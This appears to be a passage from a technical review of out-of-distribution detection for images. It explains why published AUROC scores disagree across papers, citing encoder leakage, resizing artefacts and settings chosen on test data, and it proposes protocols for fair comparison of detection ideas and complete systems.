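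With the diffusion likelihood, the ViT scores 0.914 on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.860 for DINOv2 and 0.798 for DINO. This is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it. Ding and colleagues list the five other classifiers as trained on ImageNet-21K too, yet four of them average much lower than the ViT over the four OOD datasets, and the fifth comes close to it. A direct test would be to train the same encoder with and without the OOD categories.

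Leakage can't explain every success. ImageNet has no category for house numbers, so the AlexNet features in LPIPS probably help with SVHN because they describe images well in general.

Familiar OOD data can even be harder to detect. Miyai and colleagues took encoders trained on ImageNet, added a linear classifier for the ID classes, and used other ImageNet images as the OOD data. These came from the validation and test sets, so the encoders had learned from the same categories but not from the same images. The table compares the classifier's confidence with the nearest-neighbour distance, using the same network design throughout:

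| Encoder training | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: neighbours | Caltech-101: confidence | Caltech-101: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| BYOL, no labels | 0.860 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| SwAV, no labels | 0.811 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.962 |
| MoCo v2, no labels | 0.694 | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.964 |

Their explanation is that training with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a compact group, which is likely to lie away from the ID classes. Training without labels spreads the images out, so more of them land where the linear classifier is confident. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't depend on that classifier, so it avoids the problem.

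The perfect scores for CIFAR-10 are probably partly due to image quality. CIFAR-10 images are enlarged from 32×32 pixels to 224×224, while the ImageNet photographs are much sharper, so a detector could separate them by blur alone. On Caltech-101, which consists of ordinary photographs, the nearest-neighbour distance still does well, but not perfectly. Image quality also complicates the explanation for the low confidence-based scores with CIFAR-10, because the unfamiliar datasets that Miyai and colleagues used for comparison were low-resolution too.

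### When using an encoder is reasonable

Many systems already contain a pre-trained encoder. Miyai and colleagues point out that people now often build classifiers by adding a small trained layer to one, while most OOD research still uses networks trained from scratch. In such a system, a detector that doesn't use the encoder wastes information that the system computes anyway. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the feature vector that the classifier has already produced. For a language model, Barkley and colleagues report that ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds, and it can flag a request before the model starts to answer.

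Test images that overlap with the pre-training data can also be realistic. If a plant-identification service receives a photograph of a car, the operator wants to reject it even if the encoder was trained on thousands of cars. Miyai and colleagues give a similar example, in which users of a web application deliberately submit images found online. In such cases, excluding the kinds of images the encoder was trained on would remove the inputs the operator is most likely to receive from the test.

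The leakage objection is much stronger when the danger comes from something new, such as a previously unknown disease or a fault in a new type of scanner. A high score on categories from the encoder's training data gives little reason to expect the detector to catch these. The objection also holds when the purpose is to compare detection ideas, such as whether reconstruction error is better than likelihood. If only one of the two detectors uses LPIPS, we can't tell from the result which idea is better.

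The practical argument also fails where no suitable encoder exists. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to extend to fields without a large reference dataset. An encoder from the wrong field is a poor substitute, as the tissue experiment shows.

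## Why do papers report different scores for the same method on the same pair?

The same method can look excellent in one paper and useless in another, even on the same two datasets. These are published AUROCs for five methods on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN:

| Method | AUROC | Backbone | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input complexity | 0.950 | Glow, with the FLIF codec | Serrà and colleagues (original), repeated by Heng and colleagues |
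| | 0.921 | Diffusion model | Heng and colleagues |
| | 0.835 | A newer flow, with the smallest of several files | Kamkari and colleagues |
| | 0.757 | VAE, with PNG | Li and colleagues |
| | 0.540 | Diffusion model | Javid and colleagues |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | Diffusion model | Graham and colleagues (original) |
| | 0.944 | Diffusion model | Javid and colleagues |
| | 0.876 | Diffusion model | Kamkari and colleagues |
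| | 0.390 | Diffusion model | Heng and colleagues |
| WAIC | 1.000 | Ensemble | Choi and colleagues (original), as quoted by Serrà and colleagues |
| | 0.943 | Five VAEs | Li and colleagues |
| | 0.760 | Glow | Javid and colleagues |
| | 0.143 | Glow | Heng and colleagues, from Morningstar and colleagues |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | Diffusion model | Javid and colleagues |
| | 0.091 | Diffusion model | Heng and colleagues |
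| | 0.064 | Diffusion model | Kamkari and colleagues |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | Diffusion model trained on CelebA | Heng and colleagues (original) |
| | 0.729 | Another diffusion model trained on CelebA | Javid and colleagues |

These gaps are much larger than the improvements that papers present as progress. DUO's average lead over EigenScore, for example, is 0.059.

The table also contains fewer independent measurements than it appears to. Javid and colleagues give twelve scores for each of eight older methods, and all 96 match the scores in the earlier paper by Shoushtari and colleagues to three decimal places. Fresh runs on 500 random images per group would almost never agree that closely, so the scores are almost certainly copies. Copying is reasonable here, because the two papers share an author and the later one follows the earlier one's protocol. But the 0.540 that both papers report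 for input complexity is then a single measurement, and any mistake in it appears in both.

### Two versions of input complexity that barely test it

Input complexity combines a model's likelihood with the compressed size of the input. The two papers that ran it on diffusion models also report plain likelihood, so we can see the effect of including the compressed size.

| A vs B | Heng and colleagues: likelihood | Input complexity | Javid and colleagues: likelihood | Input complexity |
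|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.574 | 0.516 | 0.599 | 0.583 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 | 0.753 | 0.755 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.636 | 0.625 |

In the version that Heng and colleagues ran, the results for the two directions add up to 1.001, 1.001 and 1.000 for the three pairs, as happens when a score doesn't depend on the training data. The file size must have outweighed the likelihood so heavily that the model made almost no difference. Serrà and colleagues got 0.923 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN by flagging small files without any model, nearly the same as the 0.921 in Heng and colleagues' version.

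In the other version, input complexity scores within 0.020 of plain likelihood on all twelve tests, so it has the opposite problem: the file size had almost no influence.

A mismatch of units could cause either problem. A CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 3 bits per dimension but about 10,000 bits in total, so mixing the two units would make one term negligible. Serrà and colleagues had released no official code, and Heng and colleagues borrowed an implementation from the likelihood regret project. Whatever the cause, 0.921 is close to a score for file size alone and 0.540 is close to a score for likelihood alone, so neither is much evidence of how well the method works with a diffusion model.

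The 0.545 for diffusion likelihood is odd because Kamkari and colleagues and Heng and colleagues both find that SVHN gets much higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, as it does with flows. A rough likelihood estimate might blur this difference, but the order of the two datasets stayed the same when Kamkari and colleagues computed the likelihood with more steps and with more random samples for the part that corrects for stretching.

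Random error also can't explain why Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.753 for CelebA vs SVHN when the other two papers report 0.105 and 0.087. Such error would pull a score towards 0.5 but not past it. What they call negative log-likelihood therefore seems to differ from what the other teams computed.

### DDPM-OOD without its encoder?

The results that Graham and colleagues reported for DDPM-OOD without LPIPS, its encoder-based distance, give a clue to the low score of 0.390.

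| A vs B | Original, pixel error only | Original, full method | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.990 | 0.795 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
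| Average | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.736 | 0.910 |

The scores from Heng and colleagues resemble those of pixel error and are lowest where pixel error is weakest. The researchers started from the official code and describe the method as judging perceptual quality, so they evidently meant to include LPIPS. Still, the simplest explanation for their scores is that LPIPS was missing from their run or had very little weight.

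Kamkari and colleagues got 0.876 and attribute the difference to the original method's use of latent diffusion, but the original did not use it. The scores more likely differ because the two teams trained different diffusion models.

Re-running someone else's code can also produce nearly the same scores. For LMD, the detector that fills in hidden squares, Heng and colleagues report 0.992 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.604 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The original scores are 0.992 and 0.607.

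### Backbones

Some disagreement is legitimate, because the same score computed from a flow and from a VAE gives two different detectors. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the backbone, and they show that its effect can depend on the pair. Kamkari and colleagues ran their own detector on a flow and on a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the most popular test, the two scored almost the same (0.936 and 0.944), but on CelebA vs SVHN the flow scored 0.949 and the diffusion model 0.747.

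The effect can be much larger between papers. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues scored 0.931 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with a PixelCNN. It scored only about 0.30 with both the flow of Kamkari and colleagues and the VAE of Li and colleagues, and Heng and colleagues quote 0.064 for Glow.

Scores can also differ when two backbones are of the same type. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, DiffPath's score falls from 0.910 to 0.729, although both teams used a diffusion model trained on CelebA. Javid and colleagues used EDM, a different recipe for training diffusion models. Over the nine tests that both papers include, DiffPath's average falls from 0.918 to 0.813, and nearly nine-tenths of that drop comes from CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and SVHN vs CelebA. On SVHN vs CelebA, the score falls from 0.979 to 0.328, which means the detector usually ranks CelebA faces as more typical of SVHN than actual SVHN images. On the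 other seven tests, the two versions are within 0.04 of each other.

The WAIC results are harder to explain. Both scores, 0.143 and 0.760, come from Glow, and Javid and colleagues say their baselines follow the scoring protocol of Morningstar and colleagues, who published the 0.143. WAIC subtracts a variance from a mean, so changing the units can reverse its ranking. The gap could also come from differences in how the Glow models were trained.

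The same two sources disagree about density of states, the method Morningstar and colleagues invented. It averages 0.928 over nine tests in the table of Heng and colleagues, but 0.726 over the same tests in the table that Javid and colleagues share with Shoushtari and colleagues. The choice of table affects how much better EigenScore looks. Its own paper reports an average of 0.930 on those tests, which is far above 0.726 but almost equal to 0.928. DUO, at 0.969, would be ahead with either score.

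The scores may differ partly because papers use different versions of the same pair. Kamkari and colleagues use a closely cropped version of CelebA, for example, so their CIFAR-10 vs CelebA isn't quite the same test as anyone else's. Such differences can't explain the disagreements on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where every image is already 32×32.

### Settings chosen after seeing the results

A method's score also depends on how its settings were chosen. Kamkari and colleagues favoured a competitor by giving the complexity correction its best weight λ, but another of their choices favoured their own detector.

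Diffusion models come in two common types. In the variance-exploding type, the image stays at full strength while the noise grows. In the variance-preserving type, the image fades as the noise grows. The researchers built on a published estimator of intrinsic dimension designed for the variance-exploding type. They tried both types, found that the variance-preserving type detected OOD data more consistently, and adapted the estimator to it.

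| A vs B | Variance-exploding | Variance-preserving |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.855 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.485 | 0.648 |
| Average of eight tests | 0.898 | 0.931 |

The average of 0.931 equals that of DDPM-OOD on the same backbone. With the other type, their detector would have averaged 0.898, though DDPM-OOD's score might have changed as well. They suggest technical reasons for preferring the variance-preserving type, such as more reliable likelihoods, but only as hypotheses to explain scores they had already seen. Their choice of flow is easier to defend because they rejected Glow mainly for artefacts in its generated images, which anyone can notice without an OOD score.

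This kind of choice can create a gap between papers, as it does for EigenScore. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 in their main results, but the fixed settings in their ablations average between 0.808 and 0.840. Javid and colleagues got 0.838, which is within that range. Almost four-fifths of the difference between the two papers comes from CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.700 and Javid and colleagues report 0.427.

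The best setting depends on the pair. Using ten noise levels instead of five raises EigenScore's result on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA from 0.448 to 0.589 but lowers it on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.778 to 0.627. The published algorithm uses a validation set to pick the number of levels and the way of averaging over repeated runs. If that set contains images from the OOD dataset, the algorithm can pick the better option for each pair, which an operator couldn't do. This would explain most of the differences in reported scores, although none of the fixed settings in the ablations gets close to 0.700 on CIFAR-100 vs CelebA.

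DiffPath has a smaller version of the same problem. Heng and colleagues tried different numbers and shapes of Gaussians in the mixture that produces the final score, but they don't give a rule for choosing among them. They also use ten steps, which had the best average on the test pairs. The number of steps matters little, since five would have given 0.929 instead of 0.931.

### Sample size

Javid and colleagues score 500 ID and 500 OOD images per test, while other papers use 10,000 or more of each. Under a standard approximation, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 is about 0.010 with 500 images per group and 0.002 with 10,000. For an AUROC near 0.5, the standard errors are about 0.018 and 0.004.

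Chance could therefore explain why EigenScore scores 0.825 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in one paper and 0.810 in the other, but not why DDPM-OOD scores 0.944 in one and 0.390 in another. Every large gap in the first table is far too big to come from sampling.

A bigger sample isn't always more informative, either. Kamkari and colleagues draw 32,768 images from each dataset, with replacement. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so most of the draws are repeats, and the result is no more precise than if they had used each image once.

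These standard errors also treat the trained model as fixed. Retraining the backbone with a different random seed can change the score, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation. Li and colleagues average their results over five runs, which gives at least some idea of how much they vary.

### Image resizing

Heng and colleagues caught an instructive error in their own work. One of their diffusion models was trained on ImageNet at 64×64, so every test image had to be resized to match. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are 32×32 and have to be enlarged, which blurs them because the new pixels are blends of neighbouring ones. CelebA and Textures images are larger and have to be shrunk, which doesn't blur them in the same way.

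In CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, every ID image is blurry and every OOD image is sharp, so a detector can separate them perfectly without using their content.

The correction has two steps:

1. Shrink the larger images to the size of the smaller ones. For CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, this means shrinking the faces to 32×32.
2. Enlarge both datasets to the size the model needs, here 64×64, with the same method.

Both groups are now equally blurry. These are DiffPath's scores before and after the correction:

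| A vs B | Simple resizing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Average of twelve tests | 0.942 | 0.850 |

Correcting the error drops DiffPath from almost perfect to chance level on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Its score on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN doesn't change, because the images in both datasets start at the same size. After the correction, DiffPath's average is 0.095 below that of the best method in the comparison, a score-matching detector that averages 0.945. With the error, the gap would have been at most 0.003.

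The same error may explain DiffPath's 0.993 on CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet, which Javid and colleagues repeat from Shoushtari and colleagues. Heng and colleagues report only an average of 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for their ImageNet model. That model scores 0.580 on CIFAR-100, so its score on Tiny ImageNet must be about 0.634. Inconsistent resizing produces jumps like the one from 0.634 to 0.993, but the two scores come from different backbones, so resizing may not be the cause.

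The correction may not remove every clue. CIFAR-10's creators got their images at 32×32 long ago, and the software used to shrink CelebA today may leave slightly different traces. Shrinking the same photographs with two programs would test whether the detector picks up these traces. If it doesn't, it should score about 0.5 at telling the two sets apart.

### Scoring a detector with two thresholds

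Two papers can report different scores even with identical images and models because they use the name AUROC for different measurements. The detector of Kamkari and colleagues has two thresholds, so plotting the FPR and TPR of every pair of thresholds produces a cloud of points instead of a curve. They report the area under the cloud's upper edge, the Pareto frontier.

With a low enough dimension threshold, the detector uses likelihood alone, so the cloud contains every point on likelihood's ROC curve. The reported area therefore can't be smaller than likelihood's AUROC, even if the second score is useless.

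In practice it can be slightly smaller, because nobody computes the whole cloud. With 32,768 images from each dataset there are more than four billion pairs of thresholds, and Kamkari and colleagues try 500,000 of them. The effect seems to appear in one of their ablations, on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, where likelihood scores 0.987 alone but 0.962 combined with the gradient norm. Their own combination doesn't seem to have this problem, since it never scores below likelihood in their 64 comparisons on real test data.

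Kamkari and colleagues argue that this area is comparable to an ordinary AUROC because an ordinary curve also shows the best TPR a detector can reach at each FPR. That is true of an ordinary curve, but an ordinary detector ranks the images without using the labels, and the threshold only sets the cutoff. With two thresholds, the labels also affect how much each score counts. There may be no single ranking of the images that would give the reported area, so it need not equal the probability that a random OOD image looks more anomalous than a random ID image.

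The paper has better evidence that the measure doesn't fully explain the high scores. Likelihood with the gradient norm is scored just as generously but reaches only 0.722 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.936 for likelihood with intrinsic dimension. Searching through thresholds also doesn't create a signal where there isn't one, since on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 likelihood alone scores 0.490 and the frontier gives 0.491.

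A fixed rule would show how much the detector loses without its own way of combining the two scores. One simple rule converts each score to a percentile among ID images and ranks every image by the lower of its two percentiles. The rule needs no OOD data, and it gives a single ordering, so an ordinary AUROC applies.

We can work out a minimum for its AUROC. Let A be the AUROC of whichever score works better on a given test. An OOD image can fail to look more anomalous than an ID image only if at least one of the ID image's two percentiles is as low as the OOD image's percentile on the better score. For the better score, the chance of this is 1 − A. It is also 1 − A for the other score, because an ID image is equally likely to be at any percentile of either score. Ignoring ties, this gives

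$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{fixed}} \ge 1 - 2(1 - A) = 2A - 1.$$

The fixed rule also can't beat the full frontier, because it only uses pairs of thresholds that are already in the cloud. With the flow as backbone, this gives the following ranges:

| A vs B | Fixed rule, lowest possible | Reported for two thresholds | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.872 | 0.936 | 0.835 |
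| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.771 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.902 | 0.951 | 0.939 |
| MNIST vs FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

Even in the worst case, the detector would beat the complexity correction on three of these four tests, though it might lose its lead on FashionMNIST vs MNIST. The minimum is less helpful when neither score works well alone, so it can't settle the comparison on harder pairs such as CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Running the fixed rule on those pairs would show whether combining likelihood and intrinsic dimension still works when nobody knows in advance which one will be needed.

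## What would a fair comparison look like?

People usually compare detectors to answer one of two questions. A researcher may ask which detection idea works better given the same resources, such as reconstruction error or likelihood. A hospital asks which complete system will catch the most unfamiliar scans, regardless of whether its performance comes from the detection idea or a good encoder.

In the experiments of Kamkari and colleagues, a reconstruction detector with a pre-trained encoder tied with their own detector, which doesn't use one. A user who already has the encoder can treat the two detectors as equally good, but a researcher comparing the methods can't ignore that only one of them used it. Users and researchers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same result, so they need separate protocols.

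### A protocol for comparing ideas

1. Declare every resource: labels, OOD examples, outside images, encoders, codecs, extra models and computation per test image. The list should include anything used to choose settings, since OOD data often slips in there. Computation needs two figures. Javid and colleagues report that DUO runs its network 197 times per image and DiffPath 10 times, yet both take just under 0.3 seconds, because DUO can do most of its runs in parallel.
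2. Rank detectors only against others with the same access. An encoder can be worth more than the difference between two ideas, and a single ranking hides which of them produced the gain.
3. Compute every score from the same trained backbone, then repeat the comparison on a second type of backbone. A better-trained model can otherwise pass for a better idea.
4. Run every pair in both directions, so that no detector can win just by flagging simple images.
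5. Include likelihood and a full-covariance Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Nearest neighbours in pixel space are another cheap baseline. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, found that a detector based on the distance to the single nearest training image was more accurate on average than a classifier's confidence or an ensemble of five classifiers.
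6. Fix every setting without the test OOD data. This covers the codec, the layer, the noise levels and the weight given to each part of a combined score.
7. Process ID and OOD images in the same way, so that blur or resizing can't give the answer away.
8. Train the backbone several times with different random seeds and report the spread. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained most methods three times. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.001 for the steadiest method and 0.155 for the least steady, so a single run of the latter would mean very little.
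9. Next to the average, report the worst pair and the largest loss against likelihood from the same backbone. A detector that scored 1.0 on eleven tests and 0.1 on the twelfth would average 0.925, which is higher than DUO's 0.897.

### Separating a resource from an idea

Grouping detectors by the resources they can access doesn't help when a resource and an idea always appear together. If only one detector uses a codec, its group contains no other detector to compare it with.

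One control is to test the resource a detector relies on, such as a compressor or an encoder, by itself. Compressed file size without any model scored 0.923 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.950 for the full input complexity method. An ImageNet encoder with a simple distance did slightly better on colour images than LMD, which combines an encoder with a diffusion model. Any detector that contains an encoder should be compared with a standard baseline that uses an encoder and nearest neighbours.

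Another control is to give the resource to the baseline. OpenOOD v1.5 contains a comparison of this kind, because a classifier trained with outlier exposure uses the same score as an ordinary one, the probability of the top class. These are the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report, averaged over the OOD datasets in each group:

| ID data | OOD group | Ordinary classifier | With outlier exposure |
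|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.901 | 0.890 |

Since the score doesn't change, the difference comes from training against the outside images. This training improves results by up to 0.08 on the CIFAR datasets and by almost nothing on ImageNet-200. A new detector that trains on the same images should have to beat the results in the right-hand column.

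The cleanest design has four cells, with each of two ideas tested both with and without the resource. Papers rarely fill in all four.

### Choosing settings without the test data

Most detectors have settings, and somebody has to choose them. Shafaei and colleagues proposed a test with three datasets, called OD-test, which works like this:

1. Train the method on the source dataset, which supplies the ID data.
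2. Use a second dataset as sample outliers, and choose the threshold and other settings that best separate it from held-out source images.
3. Measure accuracy at telling new source images from a third dataset, using equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat for every compatible choice of datasets and average the results.

The Glow figures for CIFAR-10 show why the third dataset matters. Random noise takes 15.773 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 images take 3.464, so a threshold of 8 separates them almost perfectly. But SVHN images take 2.389, so a detector tuned on noise would accept nearly all of them, and its accuracy would be about 50%, no better than guessing.

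Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such experiments per method. A network trained directly to separate the source from the second dataset did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the third. The most accurate method averaged below 80%.

OD-test has limits as a comparison of unsupervised detectors. It measures accuracy at one threshold, which depends on both how well the score ranks images and how well the threshold transfers to new outliers. That is an advantage for a user, but a researcher comparing scores would want to measure the two separately. Most of the methods also need a classifier trained with labels, and all of them use the second dataset to set their thresholds. Shafaei and colleagues describe a simpler procedure for detectors that need no outliers, but they didn't evaluate any such detectors.

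Javid and colleagues tuned a version of DUO on sample OOD images, which provides a small test of the same kind. They used CelebA images for the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN models, and CIFAR-10 images for the CelebA model. The average AUROC over twelve tests rose from 0.897 to 0.920. But the gain came entirely from the four tests in which the sample dataset was also the test dataset, where the AUROC rose by 0.075 on average. On the other eight, it fell by an average of 0.002. Even with separate images for tuning and testing, the gain didn't carry over to other kinds of outlier.

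The ordinary version of DUO relies on rotated and flipped ID images instead, both to choose the layer and to decide how much weight reconstruction error gets. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the amounts by which the alterations raise the average reconstruction error and the average sensitivity, in standard deviations of the ID scores, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores on ID images. The weight on reconstruction that gives the largest gap relative to the ID spread is

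$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho\,\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)}.$$

For CIFAR-100, Δ_R is 0.154, Δ_J is 1.265 and ρ is −0.367, which gives a γ of about 0.32. Turning a photograph on its side barely raises its reconstruction error, so the rule gives most of the weight to sensitivity. That weighting was wrong for CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, where reconstruction error alone did much better than sensitivity alone. Rotated copies are only one kind of stand-in outlier, and they can mislead when the real outliers differ from the ID data in other ways. They would help little with tissue slides, which have no right way up.

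Noise levels need a different rule. DUO borrows one from *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026), whose detector also rotates and flips images, but as part of its score. GEPC adds noise to an image, then compares the diffusion model's output with its output for a rotated, flipped or slightly shifted copy, after undoing the alteration. The two outputs should nearly agree on ID images and differ more on others.

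GEPC chooses noise levels using unaltered ID images. It computes the score at each candidate level, divides the standard deviation by the mean, and keeps the levels where this ratio is lowest. The reasoning is that a shift in the score is easier to notice when the score varies little among ID images. However, stability doesn't guarantee that the score will shift on OOD images, since a score that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but couldn't detect anything.

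These rules remove the most obvious leak, but people who design a rule have usually seen how it does on the standard pairs. A stricter check would be to freeze the whole procedure and run it on new ID data. Javid and colleagues come close to this with larger images, where DUO averages 0.999 on faces and 0.882 on objects, but they changed the list of candidate noise levels for those models.

### Benchmarks that separate detectors by access

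OpenOOD v1.5 already follows several of these steps. Zhang and colleagues group methods by whether they only add a score to a trained classifier, change the training without using outliers, or train on outliers, and they mark the best result in each group. They also draw the OOD images for training, tuning and testing from different categories. For the CIFAR datasets, they took the 800 ImageNet categories that aren't in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR, which left 597 for training. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training and test categories overlapped, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

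The 597 categories are separate from those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, but both sets of categories come from ImageNet. Some of the improvement from outlier exposure on near-OOD data may therefore come from recognising ImageNet photographs in general.

The larger problem for unsupervised detectors is that OpenOOD is built around labelled classifiers. SVHN and MNIST appear only as OOD data, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector fails when either is the ID dataset. The main results also average over several OOD datasets, although the figures for each dataset are available online.

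Rouzoumka and colleagues separate generative detectors in a similar way. Their main table has one group for methods that train a model on each ID dataset and another for methods that share a single diffusion model trained on CelebA. It also gives the number of network runs per image for the second group. This is a clear improvement on a single ranked list.

But at least one row seems to be in the wrong group. A single model assigns each image one likelihood, whichever dataset counts as ID, so the AUROCs for the two directions of a pair must add up to 1. In the table, likelihood scores 0.091 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.990 on the reverse, a total of 1.081. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the total is 1.388. These likelihoods must have come from different models for different ID datasets. Rouzoumka and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so other rows may have the same problem.

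The shared-model group also includes DDPM-OOD and LMD, both of which use a pre-trained encoder. The shared model was trained on CelebA, which is the ID dataset in three of the nine tests and the OOD dataset in two. GEPC has a higher average than SCOPED over all nine tests (0.908 vs. 0.892), but SCOPED has the higher average on the four tests without CelebA (0.805 vs. 0.793).

### Regrouping a published table

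The main results of Kamkari and colleagues are a good example to regroup because they cover eight tests with two shared backbones. Their main table marks reconstruction as the diffusion detector that had outside help, but another table marks the likelihood ratio. The main table must be right, since they write that reconstruction relies on a pre-trained encoder, while the ratio compares the losses of one diffusion model at different noise levels.

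The three columns on the right are calculated from their AUROCs. The loss is the furthest a detector falls below likelihood from the same backbone on any of the eight tests.

| Access | Backbone | Detector | Mean | Worst pair | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Flow | Likelihood | 0.549 | 0.063 | n/a |
| One model | Flow | Gradient norm | 0.386 | 0.080 | 0.916 |
| One model | Flow | Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.906 | 0.655 | 0 |
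| One model | Diffusion | Likelihood | 0.701 | 0.064 | n/a |
| One model | Diffusion | Gradient norm | 0.358 | 0.001 | 0.996 |
| One model | Diffusion | Likelihood ratio | 0.469 | 0.224 | 0.772 |
| One model | Diffusion | Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.931 | 0.648 | 0 |
| One model | Energy-based | Normalized autoencoder | 0.961 | 0.887 | n/a |
| Second model | Flow | Likelihood ratio | 0.508 | 0.099 | 0.897 |
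| Codec | Flow | Complexity correction | 0.799 | 0.479 | 0.357 |
| Encoder | Diffusion | Reconstruction | 0.931 | 0.630 | 0.012 |

Among detectors that use one flow or one diffusion model, intrinsic dimension combined with likelihood performs by far the best. The zeros in its last column are partly due to the two-threshold scoring method, which always allows the detector to use likelihood alone. The complexity correction and the flow's likelihood ratio had a different advantage, since Kamkari and colleagues used the best weight for each.

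The codec group has only one member, so it needs a control, which could use file size instead of intrinsic dimension in the same two-threshold scheme. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, this control would score at least as well as file size alone, which scored 0.923 in the experiments of Serrà and colleagues. With the datasets reversed, it would score at least as well as likelihood, which scored 0.987. Kamkari and colleagues report 0.936 and 0.987 for intrinsic dimension. A codec might therefore do almost as well on this pair, and the main advantage of intrinsic dimension would be that it comes from the model itself. The control would take very little work, but Kamkari and colleagues don't include it in their published ablations.

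The tie at 0.931 also needs a control that runs reconstruction on the same diffusion models without the encoder. Graham and colleagues got only 0.402 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from pixel error, so removing the encoder would probably lower the average.

The normalized autoencoder is designed specifically for OOD detection, which makes the images it generates somewhat worse. It is the best complete system in the table, with the best mean and the best score on its worst pair. But it has a different backbone, so we can't tell from the table whether its detection idea is better. Its lead in the mean also depends on one pair, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Without that pair, it averages 0.971, and the diffusion version of Kamkari and colleagues' detector averages 0.972.

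The choice of eight tests flatters that detector as well. In an appendix, Kamkari and colleagues compare it with likelihood on all 32 ordered pairs of their greyscale and colour datasets:

| Backbone | Mean of 8 tests | Mean of 32 tests | Worst of 8 | Worst of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.655 | 0.479 |
| Diffusion | 0.931 | 0.853 | 0.648 | 0.458 |

The two worst results in the full set have Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data and one of the CIFAR datasets as the ID data. The main table has no such pair. The competing detectors might also do badly on these pairs, but the appendix doesn't include those detectors.

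### A protocol for comparing systems

A user comparing detectors should let each one use whatever will be available in practice. Excluding a codec or encoder the user already has would only make the comparison less realistic. Choosing the tests takes more care, because they have to resemble the mistakes the system will encounter.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, show how this can work for X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. They separate three kinds of input that a diagnostic system should reject:

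- images unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray given to a chest X-ray system;
- images taken or prepared incorrectly, such as a side view when the system expects a front view;
- correctly taken images of a disease that was missing from the training data.

Many detectors did adequately on unrelated and badly prepared images. But on both chest X-ray tests with new diseases, no method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials. Averaging results over the three kinds of image would hide this, and a new disease may well be the case that worries a hospital most.

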